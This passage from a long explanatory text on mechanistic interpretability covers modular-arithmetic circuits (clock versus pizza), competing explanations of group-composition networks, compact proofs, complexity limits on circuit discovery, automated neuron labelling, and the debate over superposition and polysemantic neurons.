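*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same type of algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and has no attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why each neuron in a simple two-layer network settles on a single frequency, and traces the choice of frequency to the random starting weights.

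### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in the network can lead to a different algorithm. They used a modulus of 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the algorithm described above, which they named the clock. In a second network, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally. This network also solved the task perfectly, and its embeddings also lay on circles, but it did not add angles in the same way.

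The clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention is well suited to this because the attention weights depend on the input and multiply whatever the heads copy. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two embeddings, so the neurons in effect receive the midpoint between two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, and the network then has to compute which slices contain the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute in pairs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

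The pizza algorithm scores a candidate c at one frequency by approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The second is the clock's score. With modulus 7, both 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 equal 1. The clock gives the answer 1 a total of 3 for both sums. The pizza gives it 3 for 4 + 4, but only 0.62 + 0.22 + 0.90 = 1.75 for 3 + 5. That is still more than any other answer gets, so both algorithms always give the right answer.

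This difference let Zhong and colleagues tell the two apart. The logit of the right answer clearly depended on a − b in the network with fixed attention, but not in the standard transformer. They also measured how the logits respond to small changes in each embedding. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, changing either one should have the same effect. The two responses had a similarity of 99% with fixed attention and 33% in the standard transformer.

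As a further check, the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to a single circle and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance, but the clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. A researcher who had only thought of the clock might have attributed the rest to noise.

The pizza algorithm is weak when two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks make up for this by using several circles. With three circles left in the embedding, the pizza network was still right only 91.4% of the time, while the clock network scored 100%.

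Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between these two designs, using a setting that controls how much attention can depend on the input. As the setting increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock at a certain level, and wider networks switched at a higher level. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once.

Most of the networks, however, fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings by the paper's strict criterion, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

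*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks' different solutions to modular addition all follow one abstract algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), work from 2025 fits all known addition algorithms into an "approximate CRT" (Chinese remainder theorem) framework. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders after several divisions. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows down the possible answers, and several together leave only one. But an account that covers both the clock and pizza algorithms has to leave out the step at which they differ.

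### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition forms a group, a set whose members combine in pairs and in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine rearrangements, and explained them by generalising the clock. Their explanation uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to every member a of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. The algorithm they describe looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are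 rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

The evidence was similar to that for modular addition. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activations that corresponded to the main matrix product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks trained from different random seeds often used different representations, but the researchers concluded that all the networks followed the same general algorithm.

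In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single +1 or −1. In their explanation, a typical neuron helps check one fact, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place 1. This happens if the first rearrangement moves that object to some place m and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 1.

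The neuron can check this by addition. The second rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on m, and the first contributes a number that cancels it exactly when the places match. If they do not match, the sum may be negative. ReLU turns a negative sum into zero, which looks like a match, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. Checks for all 25 combinations of starting and final place together identify the rearrangement. The set of all rearrangements that send place 5 to place 1 is a coset, which gives the explanation its name.

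Much of the evidence fits both explanations. For the most important representation, the trace is one less than the number of places where the right answer and the candidate c agree. A network that counts agreements therefore produces the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace.

To distinguish between the explanations, Stander and colleagues replaced the networks' ReLU with an absolute value. If the neurons check whether two numbers cancel, this change should make them work better, because ReLU turns negative sums into zero and an absolute value does not. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect an improvement. Across 128 networks, the change reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, even though the networks had not been trained with an absolute value.

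### Proofs as a test of explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a test that relies less on judgement. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same thing with less work, because they know which inputs they can treat alike and which parts they can ignore.

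They tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy the number they attend to. A proof can use this explanation, but it must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false.

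On average over 151 networks, checking all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave the true accuracy, 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof based on the full explanation took about 2²¹ operations and guaranteed at least 70.2%. Proofs of a given length tended to guarantee higher accuracy for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

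The guarantees weaken because the real weights differ slightly from the simple explanation. In practice these small errors mostly do not build up, but a proof has to allow for their worst combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices one by one, the guarantee became worthless even though the actual error was small. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small, which would be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers.

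Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the test to the dispute over rearrangements. Neither earlier explanation gave a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that both had missed. The main representation consists of four-by-four matrices that shuffle five evenly spaced vectors the way a rearrangement shuffles five objects. Each neuron works with one pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

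This explains both sides' earlier observations that the entries of the matrices appear in the weights and that a neuron's input from each rearrangement depends only on the coset. It also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The less common one shuffles at least ten vectors, so it needs 100 neurons.

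Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For about half the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was 0%. On inspection, many of these did not follow the new explanation either. All 100 networks had the weight patterns that the two earlier papers describe, so those patterns alone are not enough to determine how a network computes its answer.

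They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So interventions can refute an explanation, but passing them is weaker support than it seems. A strong guarantee from a proof, by contrast, is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one may only mean that the proof's estimates were too pessimistic.

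*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) derives from the training dynamics why each neuron ends up with a single component of the group's structure. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation, because explanations that are both accurate and simple score better under them.

### Why this was possible, and what language models lack

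In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer to every question before they examined the network. But nobody has a formula for the right next word in a conversation, so researchers have no known function to look for in a language model's weights.

The researchers could also run the network on every input. This let Nanda and colleagues compute exact Fourier transforms of the logits, and it let Gross and colleagues compare their guarantees with the true accuracy. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of only ten tokens. Any test covers a tiny sample of these, and an explanation that fits the sample may fail on other inputs.

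Mathematicians had also worked out the relevant structures long before. Waves are the natural way to describe modular addition, and someone who looks at the weights in this form sees five frequencies instead of thousands of unrelated numbers. Earlier researchers who looked for waves in networks trained on modular multiplication lacked the right description, and they reported that all frequencies were present, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* connects the task to discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With modulus 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1. If one puts the numbers in the order of these exponents, multiplication becomes another walk round a circle, but nobody knows an equivalent reordering for language.

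Stander and colleagues had all of these advantages and still found the work hard and the circuits surprising. Their networks also had only one task, so almost anything that did not contribute to it was noise. In a language model, a part that contributes nothing to one task may be essential to another.

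## What size does to analysis

Anyone can download and print the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model that Meta released in 2024. There are about 8 billion numbers, and someone who read one per second, day and night, would need about 250 years to finish. The largest open model in the insecure-code experiments has 671 billion parameters, which would take about 21,000 years to read at the same rate.

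Neurons are a more manageable unit. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Spending one minute on each neuron would take about 7,600 hours, nearly four years of full-time work, and a minute is optimistic. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an expert took six hours to describe 100 of these neurons by hand. At that pace, the whole model would take about 27,500 hours.

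Studying neurons one at a time would show what each responds to, but not how they work together. There are about 10¹¹ pairs of neurons, and most behaviours probably involve more than two. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has only 144 attention heads. If a circuit is the subset of heads that carries out one task, each head is either in it or not, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible circuits, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years. Any practical search therefore skips almost all the candidates and depends on assumptions about where to look.

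### Why a weight means nothing alone

Sheer length would matter less if each weight had a meaning of its own, as each entry in a phone book does. A very small network is enough to show that it doesn't. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use an example with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output. A network of this shape can compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x = 3, the first neuron outputs 3 and the second 0, so the result is 3. For x = −3, the first outputs 0 and the second 3, so the result is −3. The network copies its input, but you can't tell this from any one of its four weights, which are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If only the last weight changes, from −1 to 1, the network computes the absolute value of x instead.

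The effect of a weight also depends on the input. Raising the first weight from 1 to 2 doubles the output for x = 3 but does not change it for x = −3, because the first neuron is off for that input.

Gyges points out that every word of a poem a language model writes depends on every word of the request, the words already written, a small random factor and all the numbers in the network. These dependencies run through dozens of layers. A computer can trace them, but a summary is usually either uninformative or still too much to take in.

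### Questions that are hard for computers

Perhaps a computer could do the analysis and report only the answer. Several researchers have studied how hard this is using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time to solve them grows with their size. A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. The class NP contains problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, even if they are hard to find. The hardest of these are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them, but most computer scientists believe that none exists.

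Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. For a network that advises pilots, this could be an input where another aircraft is close and on a collision course, but the network advises no action. Checking a suspected input only requires running the network on it, but finding one is hard. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is just a weighted sum of its inputs, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 10⁹⁰.

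Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked which kinds of model are easier to explain. They imagine a journal that uses a program to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, or for a few facts that were enough to reject it whatever else it contained, such as its length and font size. The author might also ask what share of papers with a certain property get in. For models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, the results were:

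| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are there k or fewer features that settle the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of features settle the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
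| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In a coNP-complete problem, a "no" is easy to check but a "yes" is hard to establish. Researchers believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, and #P is a class of hard counting problems. On the first three questions, multilayer networks are harder to analyze than both other kinds of model. On the last, linear models are in the same class as multilayer networks, but a fast algorithm can approximate the count for linear models, and probably none can for multilayer networks.

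In a linear model, each feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. To find the smallest input change that alters the output, one can rank the features by how strongly they support the current output and flip them in order, starting with the strongest. In a model with a hidden layer, flipping one feature can switch a neuron off and so change the effect of another feature. Because a feature's effect can depend on the others, the features have no fixed ranking, and a weight has no fixed meaning.

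These questions are about the inputs to a whole network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the network's parts in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One of their questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, with everything else removed, gives the same output as the full network on one particular input. This problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

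Restricting the question to shallow networks doesn't help much. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues found similar obstacles for ablation, which looks for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and for activation patching, which looks for a small set of activations that carry the output over when copied from one run into another. The proofs are for multilayer networks without attention, but transformers contain such networks as their neuron layers.

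Some useful questions are easy to answer. One can quickly find a circuit that reproduces an output, and a neuron that the circuit can't work without, by removing neurons one by one until the output changes and then putting the last one back. The remaining circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method from 2023, which removes a component whenever the effect on behaviour is small enough, mostly finds circuits of this kind. This could explain why its circuits often include unnecessary parts, and why they may match the model on the test inputs but not on others.

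### Are trained networks hard?

All of these worst-case results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but some networks may still be easy to analyze. The proofs construct networks that encode known hard problems, such as logic puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work.

Katz and colleagues also gave a practical reason for optimism in the paper with their hardness proof. Their program, Reluplex, starts with a standard method for linear problems and lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations, considering a neuron's on and off cases separately only when it has to. They ran it on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the speed of the other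 aircraft.

Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking two such properties took about 11 hours in total. It also found an input on which one network gave the wrong advice, which confirmed a fault seen in simulations. A property about distant, slower aircraft was harder to prove. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Even so, it needed only about 37,000 case distinctions per network on average, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

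These networks are very small by current standards, and the properties were easy to write as conditions on a few numbers. But nobody can write "this answer would mislead the user" as a linear condition on a model's inputs and outputs. A proof that a network never gives a certain output also doesn't explain how it arrives at the outputs it does give.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far points the other way. Existing methods often disagree with each other and return circuits that don't behave like the model. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. A helpful structure may also go unnoticed until someone finds the right way to describe it, as with the networks trained on modular arithmetic. Work continues on narrower versions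 of the problem. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

Complexity results also concern computing time, but much of the difficulty is in human understanding. Suppose a computer could instantly find the smallest circuit for some behaviour, and that circuit had 50,000 neurons. Researchers would have the exact circuit but still wouldn't know how it works.

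*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) is nevertheless optimistic about reading whole networks. It compares the task to molecular biology and neuroscience, whose subjects must also have looked hopelessly complex at first, and expects it to take similar effort. Experiments on networks are also much faster and cheaper than experiments on cells. But the paper concedes that most detailed work had been on small models, while the leading models were growing much faster. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) still found that most research addressed only parts of that goal.

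### Having models describe neurons

Adolfi and colleagues found it easy to identify which neurons respond to every input on one list and to none on another, since a computer only has to run the network on both lists and compare the results. Most attempts to deal with size rely on this kind of measurement. They use a language model to label neurons one at a time instead of searching for circuits.

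Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They collected the text passages that activated a neuron most. They gave GPT-4 these passages, with the neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4 only the description and new text, and it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a useless description.

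Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "between late March and June" are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 6. The second model might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10 from the description "names of months", for a score of 0.95. If the description were "anything to do with time", the model might also predict 10 for "late", and the score would drop to 0.63. A description that is too broad therefore scores lower, as long as the test text contains words that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

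Bills and colleagues applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and the average score was 0.151. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method also worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. This is discouraging because the method is supposed to make large models easier to analyze.

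Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, improved the method and described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of the model trained for chat. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each got two descriptions. One neuron, for example, had its highest activations on text about eastern places and its lowest on text about the Pacific Northwest.

The main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. Choi and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on the best descriptions for 2,000 neurons and then had it write 25 candidates for each neuron in the network. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the activations,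 because a large model would have been too slow for so many candidates.

On the 100 neurons that the human expert had described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The scoring model had been trained on similar automatic descriptions, which could explain part of the gap, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model that had no such training. The scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions were still slightly ahead, but the scores depend heavily on which model does the scoring, so one can't directly compare 0.61 with OpenAI's 0.151.

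The whole run cost about $21,000, or less than 5 cents per neuron. Costs have fallen for other parts of networks as well. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features extracted from GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on which language model wrote the labels, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. All these explainer models are now outdated. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote better descriptions, so a current one would probably do better.

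Labelling can also use new examples made to test a description. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 generate counterexamples to a description and then revise it based on the neuron's responses. An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, can design such experiments by itself. MAIA, a 2024 system for image models, forms a hypothesis about a neuron, generates or edits pictures to test it, and uses the results to plan the next experiment. This can reveal that a neuron fails to respond where its description implies it should, which a collection of its strongest responses can't show. But several rounds of experiments take much more computation than writing one description, and Choi and colleagues avoided such methods for this reason. Agents also don't reduce the number of possible circuits, although they reduce the human work each experiment takes.

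### What the scores miss

Researchers score a neuron's description mostly on text that strongly activates the neuron. Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 passages with very high activations and 5 random ones. But a neuron may influence an answer at a much lower activation, and in some cases they found that the behaviour they were studying depended on this lower range. A description can therefore score well but explain little of what the neuron does in an ordinary conversation.

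A high score also doesn't establish that the neuron affects the model in the way its description suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two claims that someone might make by labeling a neuron "names of months". The first is that the neuron responds to all mentions of months and nothing else. The second is that the model uses the neuron to handle months, so changing its activation should change what the model does with them. Correlation on selected passages only partly tests the first claim and doesn't test the second. Choi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that automatic descriptions often lack precision, and in their own model they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

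The scoring model may also learn to interpret descriptions in ways no person would, because its training rewards only accurate predictions. It may then give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to people. Networks with random weights can also get good scores, which suggests that a score partly reflects patterns in the text.

Even a finished list of neuron labels is too long to read. Choi and colleagues built an interface that groups the neurons relevant to a user's question, and people used it to find unexpected associations behind some of the model's known errors. In trials, the grouping sometimes missed the useful clusters. Labels are far easier to search than raw numbers, but someone still has to work out which ones matter for a given answer.

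Even a million correct labels would not show how a network reaches its decisions. In the small network that copies its input, the first neuron responds to positive numbers and the second to negative ones. The same labels are correct for the network that computes the absolute value, but the two networks give opposite answers for every negative number because they weight the second neuron's output differently. A label describes what makes a neuron active, while a decision also depends on how the outgoing weights combine that neuron's output with those of all the other active neurons. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions cover what a model represents and not how it reaches a decision.

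## Neurons that respond to several things

A label can sum up a neuron only if the neuron does one describable thing, and many neurons do not seem to do just one. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in one of the network's later layers that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic, linguists' term for words with several meanings.

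Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret. A large positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector presumably means that wheels count as evidence of a car. But if each neuron responds to three unrelated things, the weight between them could reflect any of nine relations, or several at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier to the original attempt to reverse-engineer InceptionV1.

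Not every neuron responds to several things. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves, each to curves at a particular angle. The article *Curve Detectors* reports finding no meaningful second function in these neurons, based on images that activated them weakly as well as strongly.

*Zoom In* also described a case that might explain the confusing neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by their windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread this car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. A dog and a car seldom appear in the same place in a picture, so later neurons could in principle still distinguish the two. The researchers called this superposition.

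### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, studied superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they chose the features themselves. An input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one with m numbers,

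h = Wx,

and then tries to reconstruct the original from it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature has its own column in W, which is the direction that represents it in h. The table WᵀW contains the inner product of every pair of directions. If two directions are perpendicular, their inner product is zero and neither feature affects the other's reconstruction. Otherwise, some of one feature leaks into the other, which the paper calls interference. The constant b can push a small amount of leakage below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

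The network stored more features when its inputs were sparser. Given five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions to store them in, a network trained on inputs without zeros gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced evenly around a circle. Without the ReLU, the network always kept only the most important features.

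The five-feature solution is simple enough to check by hand. The directions are 72 degrees apart, at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The inner product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the other pairs. If every b is −0.309 and only the feature at 0 degrees is active, with the value 1, its reconstruction is 1 − 0.309 = 0.69. Its neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two get −0.809 − 0.309, which the ReLU turns into 0. The network's output is therefore too low for the active feature but correct for the four inactive ones.

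With two active features, the outcome depends on which two they are:

| Active features | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 72° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 144° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, each adds 0.309 to the other. This cancels the 0.309 subtracted from every feature, so the reconstruction is exact. When the features at 0 and 144 degrees are active instead, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so both disappear. The feature between them is inactive, but it receives 0.309 from each and ends up at 0.31 after the subtraction. The popular essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of the same kind of mistake, in which a network that packs several concepts into two neurons might take "dog" and "heart" together for "apple".

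The scheme therefore works only when features rarely occur together. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the ratio of inputs with a destructive pair to inputs with a single active feature is p/(1 − p). This ratio is 1 to 99 at p = 0.01 and 1 to 1 at p = 0.5.

An alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average for the other three. Suppose active features always have the value 1 and all five matter equally. At p = 0.1, the expected squared error is about 0.12 for the five-feature scheme and 0.27 for the alternative. At p = 0.5, it is 1.47 for the five-feature scheme and 0.75 for the alternative. Training adjusts the model only to lower the loss, so it tends to produce overlapping directions when features are rare and separate ones when they are common.

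The two numbers in h are confusing when examined one at a time. The first is 1 for the feature at 0 degrees, 0.31 for two others and −0.81 for the remaining two, so it responds to all five features even though each feature has a definite direction. Elhage and colleagues also tried a version with a ReLU on the compressed numbers, which makes them behave like ordinary neurons. Most of these neurons responded to a single feature when inputs were dense, but more of them responded to several as sparsity rose.

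Large networks have much more room for such schemes. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, and the number of directions that stay nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. But the small overlaps add up. If 100 other features are active at once, their combined effect on an absent feature is typically about 0.16, so even a large network needs most of its features to be off most of the time.

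### From the toy to a real network

The toy model shows that gradient descent can produce superposition and that polysemantic neurons can result. But its features were given in advance, and nobody has a list of the features in InceptionV1 or a language model. Neurons in those models may look polysemantic for some other reason.

Some evidence pointed to superposition in real models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes limited to a few neurons and varied how many they could use. In early layers, features such as two-word phrases were easier to detect from a combination of neurons than from any single neuron, and each of those neurons also responded to other text. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether the text was French. The study dates from 2023, and its largest model had 6.9 billion parameters.

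Chance is another possible cause. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed that polysemantic neurons can appear even in a network with more than enough neurons for all its features. Because the starting weights are random, two features sometimes begin with their strongest connection to the same neuron, and training can then reinforce both connections. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. These pairs are as arbitrary as those in superposition, but they don't benefit the network.

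In recent language models, the design of the neurons themselves is also a source of confusion. Most of these models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums, here g and u, and multiply them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u.

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Its value is close to g when g is large and positive, and is a small negative number, never below −0.28, when g is negative. If u is 3, the activation is 5.28 when g = 2 and −0.72 when g = −2. If u is −3, the two results are −5.28 and 0.72. Positive and negative activations can therefore each arise in two ways. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that shows example texts for each of the four sign combinations, and found that the combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A researcher who lists all of a neuron's strong activations together, whatever their signs, may mistake several orderly groups for an arbitrary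 mixture.

A neuron may also look arbitrary from its inputs but consistent from its outputs. Each neuron in a transformer multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the vector of the token it is processing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active when the text concerns a password-cracking program or the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics share a name, since the program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The automatic description of the neuron's inputs, from the project by Choi and colleagues, doesn't include the name.

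### Circles and curves

The toy model also assumes that each feature is a single direction and can only be more or less active. Some language model features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another. They asked two of the models to do calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. When they moved the internal representation to a different point on the circle, the answer changed to match. The models were therefore using the circle, much like the small networks that add numbers on a clock.

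A straight line between two points on a circle leaves the circle, and the points along it can be meaningless. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre and corresponds to no day. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a similar problem in a model of a car that drives up and down a hill. When the researchers moved the model's activation in a straight line from one position of the car to another, the output became nonsensical along the way. Some lines crossed the activation for a third position, and the car jumped there.

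A model can also represent a single quantity, such as position, along a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve that twists through several dimensions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, explains that for images, the representation of a rabbit takes up a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

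These shapes complicate the idea of superposition. The five features in the toy model also lie on a circle, but the network would do equally well with them in any order. For the days of the week, the order is the most useful part. A researcher who assumed one direction per feature would describe the week as seven overlapping features and might attribute the overlap to a lack of space, when it can also mean that the features are related.

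### The V-shape

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had worked on the cat-and-car neuron, gave a different account of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and much of the field misread the main evidence for superposition. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

He looked again at the images that activate the neuron and proposed that they share a V shape, found in the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, round shapes inhibit it, and a revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does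 still detect cats and cars, through the V shape they share.

The V is a better explanation than "cats and cars" to the extent that it predicts more, since "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to the corner of a pool table. But a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two things, and Cammarata knew the images before he proposed the V. A fair control would be to mix the top images of two randomly chosen neurons and see how often people find a convincing shared shape in those too.

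Cammarata, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, makes a similar case about language models. He found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali, and he thought he had finally found a truly arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali led back to "pr" too. Since "pr" is common in English, the match is convincing only if it holds for the exact words that activate the neuron.

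*Zoom In* proposed that the network stored the car across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now also reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another. His report removes the best-known example of superposition in a real network's connections, though it doesn't rule out other examples.

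### Recursive generalisation

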